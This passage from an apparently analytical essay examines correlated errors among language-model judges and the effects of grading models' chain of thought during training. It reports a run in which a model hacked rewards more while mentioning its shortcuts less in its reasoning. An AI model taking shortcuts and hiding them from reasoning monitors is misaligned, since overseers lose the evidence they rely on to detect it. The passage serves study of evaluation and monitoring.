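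Nine models then judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against the smaller model's 41%.

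In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, again across different developers. Harder questions explained little of this. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The pattern may not carry over to judges that evaluate robot behavior or long answers.

Later studies looked at panels of judges directly. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

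k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

separate judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implies or contradicts the other. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

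An "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But people made more independent judgments on the same items than the models did, with an effective number of 5.8. The gap was similar in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

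Stronger models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers, where the task was to pick the better one:

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
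| Six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models together | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models made the panel much more independent but no more accurate than the best three. A developer who wants the fewest wrong grades should therefore use the strongest judges, but needs something different from them to find the errors they share.

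The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to the same 3.3% of questions in a mixed set, while a standard calculation from their average correlation had predicted about 0.1%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but didn't reduce this kind of shared failure. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough to establish that both are right.

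*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. So some pairs of models may check each other quite well on some kinds of task. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

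### A reward applied to the wrong text

A sensible rule can still do damage if it applies to the wrong thing. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text to catch misbehaviour. Google examined a training run in which the written reasoning affected the reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

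During training, the model discussed shortcuts in its reasoning 61% less, measured by how often it used terms related to hacking. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that training on the reasoning made it mention them less.

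The run was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. The result is worrying because the training affected the evidence people would use to find the problem. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

Developers have also accidentally graded released models' reasoning (their chain of thought, or CoT) during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some training runs for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the mistake. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally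 grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed. The harm is therefore not inevitable, and may depend on how much of the training the mistake affects.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in training three models. It affected 8% of training environments, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of the grader's input would probably have exposed it. If each sample had an 8% chance of showing the fault, an audit of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. But the auditor would have to know that the grader's input should not include the model's reasoning.

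The author also guesses, while calling it wild speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, the trouble came partly from too little central control over the specification, which is a reason to concentrate it.

### One text that people can correct

People wrote poor rewards long before machines did. In Booth and colleagues' study, more than half the participants submitted a faulty reward for a very simple task. If a company has hundreds of hand-written rewards, each in a different project's code, probably nobody will ever read them all. The choices are then less concentrated, but people don't have more control over them.

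A single written specification is easier to examine. Readers can dispute a particular sentence, and changing that sentence affects every later use. Even a large set of rubrics is easier to examine than unrecorded judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues needed written criteria to discover that their rubrics mostly rewarded including things. A developer who wants more weight on accuracy can change the instructions for writing rubrics and regenerate them all.

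In a related debate about hiring and lending, critics worry about many organisations relying on one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures occur together. But Raghavan, who helped to formalise this worry, has since argued with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the common objections to a single algorithm fail, and that the remaining ones have some force but aren't decisive in general.

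Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring has evidence for both sides. Twenty firms were filling the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the 20% may simply have been unsuitable, and random rankings would be a bad way to hire. But if the models shared a mistake about an applicant, applying to more firms didn't help much.

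The case for a single specification is weaker where people can read it but don't, or where much of it isn't in the text. The success check in Eureka's kettle task didn't test for water, even though the code was available. However carefully people edit a constitution or a rubric, what "friendly" or "dismissive" means in each case depends on the model. Editors can correct the wording, but they have to test the model to find out how it applies those words.

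### When each effect wins

Automation reduces the burden most clearly when many tasks have largely the same requirements, the people checking can see the faults, and corrections are made before anyone relies on the trained system. Under those conditions, the company in the example saves 700 hours, and its checkers will probably find a shared fault within a few dozen checks.

Concentration is the larger effect when the tasks differ in ways that the shared specification leaves out, as when a general medical rubric rewards a long list but a worried parent needs one clear instruction. It is also the larger effect when the same model, or one with similar blind spots, writes the reward, judges the result and checks the judge. More optimisation makes this worse because training has more opportunity to find flaws that none of these steps catches. None of this depends on how many hours people save,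 so a project can take far less human time and still become much more fragile.

The company could use some of the time it saved to reduce the risk. Suppose it picks ten of the 100 tasks at random and spends ten extra hours checking each, using force sensors and people who had no part in building the judge. If each check has an even chance of exposing a fault in the judge, all ten would miss it only about one time in a thousand. The checks would take 100 of the 700 hours. But if a fault affects only one task, because that task's description left something out, there is a 90% chance that the sample doesn't include that task.
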